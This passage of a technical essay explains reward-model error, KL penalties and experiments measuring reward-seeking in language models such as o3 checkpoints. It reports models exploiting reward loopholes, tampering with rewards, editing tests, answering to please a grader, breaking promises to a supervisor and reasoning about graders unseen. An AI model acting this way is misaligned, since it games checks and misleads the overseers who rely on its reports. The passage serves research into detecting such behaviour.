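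This is covariate shift, because the true value of each action stays the same while the distribution of actions changes. The overrated action goes from 0.1% of the data to all of it, so its importance weight is 1,000, and the average error of the learned reward rises from 0.001 to 1. Unlike the shift from $[0,1]$ to $[1,2]$ in the regression example, this shift favours actions that $\hat r$ rates too highly, because the policy maximizes $\hat r$. If the same 0.1% of the data were instead an action worth 1 that the learned reward rated 0, the average error on the original data would be the same, but the policy would lose only 0.1 by choosing the action worth 0.9.

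Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If the data cover every action in every state, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, some data distributions allow a reward model to have that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

With a single decision, both halves take a few lines. Let $D(a)$ be the share of action $a$ in the data, $\varepsilon$ the average error, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the one that the learned reward ranks highest. Since $\hat r(\hat a)\ge\hat r(a^*)$,

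$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\;\le\;|r(a^*)-\hat r(a^*)|+|\hat r(\hat a)-r(\hat a)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\min_a D(a)}.$$

In the example the bound is $0.001/0.001=1$, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. For the other half, if a bad action makes up at most $\varepsilon$ of the data and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learned reward can give that action the highest score, be exact everywhere else, and still have an average error of at most $\varepsilon$.

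The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so almost all of them have a negligible share of any data set, which makes errors in the grader hard to avoid. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested whether models find such errors in practice, using four games with different loopholes, including one in which the model could tamper with its reward and one in which it evaluated itself. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

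In *Misleading Meta-Objectives and Hidden Incentives for Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues (2019) studied the broader problem of learners that change the distribution of their own inputs, as when a recommender system alters its users' tastes or drives some of them away. They also showed that adding an outer layer of learning can reveal an incentive to cause such shifts. A policy trained on a learned reward changes the grader's inputs even without that incentive, because its responses change as it learns to score higher. In the example, fresh human judgments of the policy's current responses would expose the error immediately, because the policy now always gives the overrated response.

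### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers often limit the shift by penalizing the policy for departing from its starting point $\pi_0$. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact maximizer is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}.$$

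Suppose the starting policy matches the data, so it takes the overrated action 0.1% of the time, the best action 9.9% of the time, and an ordinary action worth 0.5 the remaining 90% of the time.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of the overrated action | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
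| 0.02 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward peaks at about 0.85 near $\beta=0.07$ and then falls sharply. Moving from the best action to the overrated one gains 0.1 in learned reward but adds $\beta\ln 99\approx4.6\beta$ to the penalty, so the overrated action becomes the more likely of the two once $\beta$ falls below about 0.022. As with early stopping, the best penalty strength depends on errors that the developer hasn't found.

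A penalty that works for one error may fail for another of the same average size. Suppose the overrated action is half as common and the learned reward model gives it a reward of 2. The average error is still 0.001, but at $\beta=0.05$ the policy takes this action almost every time. Fluri and colleagues prove that low error can still come with high regret under penalties of this kind.

### An objective made of beliefs about the grader

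A policy can learn to edit test files without representing the grader at all. Training can reinforce this habit just as it reinforced running to the right in CoinRun. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-hacking, meaning actions that earn high reward but that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn high reward and doing it. A model that considers hardcoding the expected test outputs, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

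We can write a reward-seeking policy as

$$a(x)=\arg\max_a\sum_g b(g\mid x)\,g(x,a),$$

where $g$ runs over possible graders and $b(g\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to each of them. A "belief" here is just information, stored in the weights or read from the prompt, that affects the output in this way. Nobody has found this formula inside a language model. It is a compact description of behaviour, and it shows how this inner objective differs from the earlier ones. A CoinRun agent that runs right does so whatever it sees, but a reward-seeking model can act quite differently when a few words in its input change its estimate of who is grading.

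*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example involving an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

A reward-seeker with accurate beliefs has no objective gap in training, because its inner objective is the outer loss with the sign reversed. Mistaken beliefs about the grader can add a solver gap, which further training tends to reduce. The problems arise wherever the grader is wrong, because the outer loss then differs from its target, and in deployment, where there may be no grader.

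The remedy that worked in games may not work here. When the coin was placed at random, agents that only ran right lost reward, but no training environment penalizes a model for aiming to satisfy the grader, because the grader determines the reward in all of them.

### Teaching one model two opposite beliefs

If the two rules produce the same behaviour in training, observing more of that behaviour won't show which one the model learned. Højmark and colleagues instead change what a model believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the longer version of their work, describes the method in detail.

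The researchers fine-tune the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if some claim were true. They don't use the simpler method of stating the claim in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show a model acting on that information.

A single belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and starts writing them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore train two copies. In the first, the grader favours a feature and some other authority favours its opposite. In the second, the preferences are reversed. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's programs and a share $p_2$ of the second copy's, their main measure is the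 difference in log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The features were list comprehensions, double quotes and a cautious style of error handling, none of which is right or wrong.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because gpt-oss-120b already did so before that training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on unit tests. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the shift towards the grader's preferred list style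 rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over each of the three rival authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. When the documents contrasted two of the rivals instead, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. More training therefore did not simply make the model more responsive to any authority it had read about.

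The rise was clear on short Python tasks and a task about promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on two of the other evaluations that the researchers examined most closely.

The most striking results come from a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, which it then needs to finish the job. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

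| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so nearly all of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty in the second condition is therefore weak evidence that it would stay honest if it thought the grader had changed. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which gives the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

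The checkpoints' written reasoning would not have revealed this difference. On evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Evidence from inside other models suggests that models can also reason about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less exploitable environments differently, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

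### How far the measurement reaches

All of the evidence about change over training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), published under the pseudonym vigji, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against Meinke's view that models now converge on reward-seeking. But the null result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method gave reliable results, and they warn that a poor set-up on a new model could look like an absence of reward-seeking.

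Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to hack its reward can raise or lower that tendency. Højmark and colleagues avoided describing model behavior in their documents and fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same set, so flaws in the documents alone can't explain a difference between checkpoints. A later checkpoint might still learn or recall the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and the effect of longer reasoning, and concluded that neither accounts for the trend. They did not broadly compare the models' responses to unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning.

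### Why a trait spreads during training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model trait more common. They verified the framework on several training pipelines and models, and it quantifies arguments that had been mostly verbal.

The basic mathematics of selection comes from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 for a response that has some trait and 0 otherwise, and let $T_t$ be the share of responses with the trait after $t$ updates. If update $t$ multiplies the probability of each response by a factor $\omega_t$, then $T_{t+1}$ is the average of $\omega_t s$. The average of $\omega_t$ is 1, so

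$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t,s).$$

This is a form of the Price equation, on which a separate framework, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), relies. Suppose 10% of responses involve reasoning about the grader, and that these pass 80% of the time while the others pass 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.62. If an update multiplies each probability by one plus the reward minus this average, the covariance is

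$$0.1\times0.9\times(0.8-0.6)=0.018,$$

and the trait's share rises from 10% to 11.8%. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. It only has to occur more often in responses that earn it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows this in a small simulation that keeps the rewards fixed and changes only which responses have the trait. The reward follows the same course every time, while the trait does not.

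The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar equation to a working language model. Many training methods divide each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the rewards for that prompt. The covariance rule then becomes

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,r)}{\sigma_R},\qquad\text{and for the reward itself}\qquad\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

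with $\kappa\eta$ a single learning constant. Learning stops when all responses to a prompt earn the same. The Beam developers fitted the constant on one run and predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between prediction and outcome. Using measurements from before reinforcement learning began, they also predicted whether a given reward would amplify or suppress bad habits such as needless formatting, and changed the rewards accordingly.

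### Variety and strategies that work everywhere

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because reasoning about the grader can help in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one.

In a simplified calculation of this mechanism, a model starts with three strategies for each environment and chooses among them in proportion to their weights. The default has weight 1, a trick that works only in that environment has weight 0.01, and reasoning about the grader has weight 0.0001. Each training step raises the log-weight of the current environment's trick by 0.02 and raises the log-weight of reasoning about the grader by 0.01 in every environment. Training lasts 1,000 steps in total.

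With one environment, the trick's log-weight rises by 20 and the general strategy's by 10, and the model uses the trick almost always. With ten environments, each trick gets only 100 steps and gains 2. The general strategy still gains 10. The model then reasons about the grader about 67% of the time and uses the local trick 2% of the time, although the trick is the faster one to learn wherever it applies. (Real gains would shrink as the reward approached its maximum, so only the direction of the effect is worth taking from these numbers.)

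In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary where reward-seeking takes over is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. In a loosely similar way, transformers trained on regression moved from stored answers to a general method when they were trained on more tasks.

Training on varied environments removes shortcuts that fail in some of them, and the same process can strengthen a strategy that works in all of them. The o3 checkpoints do not test this hypothesis, because they differ in training length, not in the variety of their environments. The Beam results do not test it either, because they concern how well the equations forecast a run. A direct test would train copies of one model with equal compute, some on few environments and others on many, and compare their grader gaps.

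### Other motives that fit the same behaviour

Even if the measured trend is entirely real, the model's motive may be something other than reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who examined o3's reasoning late in this kind of training argues that nobody can tell what the model's goal was, and rejects the reassuring view that it was only seeking reward on the current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and that they carry different risks. All of these motives could produce the same grader gap, but they may lead to different behaviour once the model expects that no grader can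 affect it.

*RL creates split personas* proposes that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt, in each context, the character most likely to earn reward there, along with that character's values and beliefs. The model would therefore have no single motive across situations, and could cheat in something that resembles a training environment but behave well in ordinary conversation. The post reports no new experiments, but its idea is compatible with the o3 results, which come almost entirely from coding tasks like those on which models are heavily trained with reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular distribution of inputs. Running their two-belief test on ordinary conversations would help to distinguish the split-persona idea from a general tendency to seek reward, which should produce a grader gap there too.
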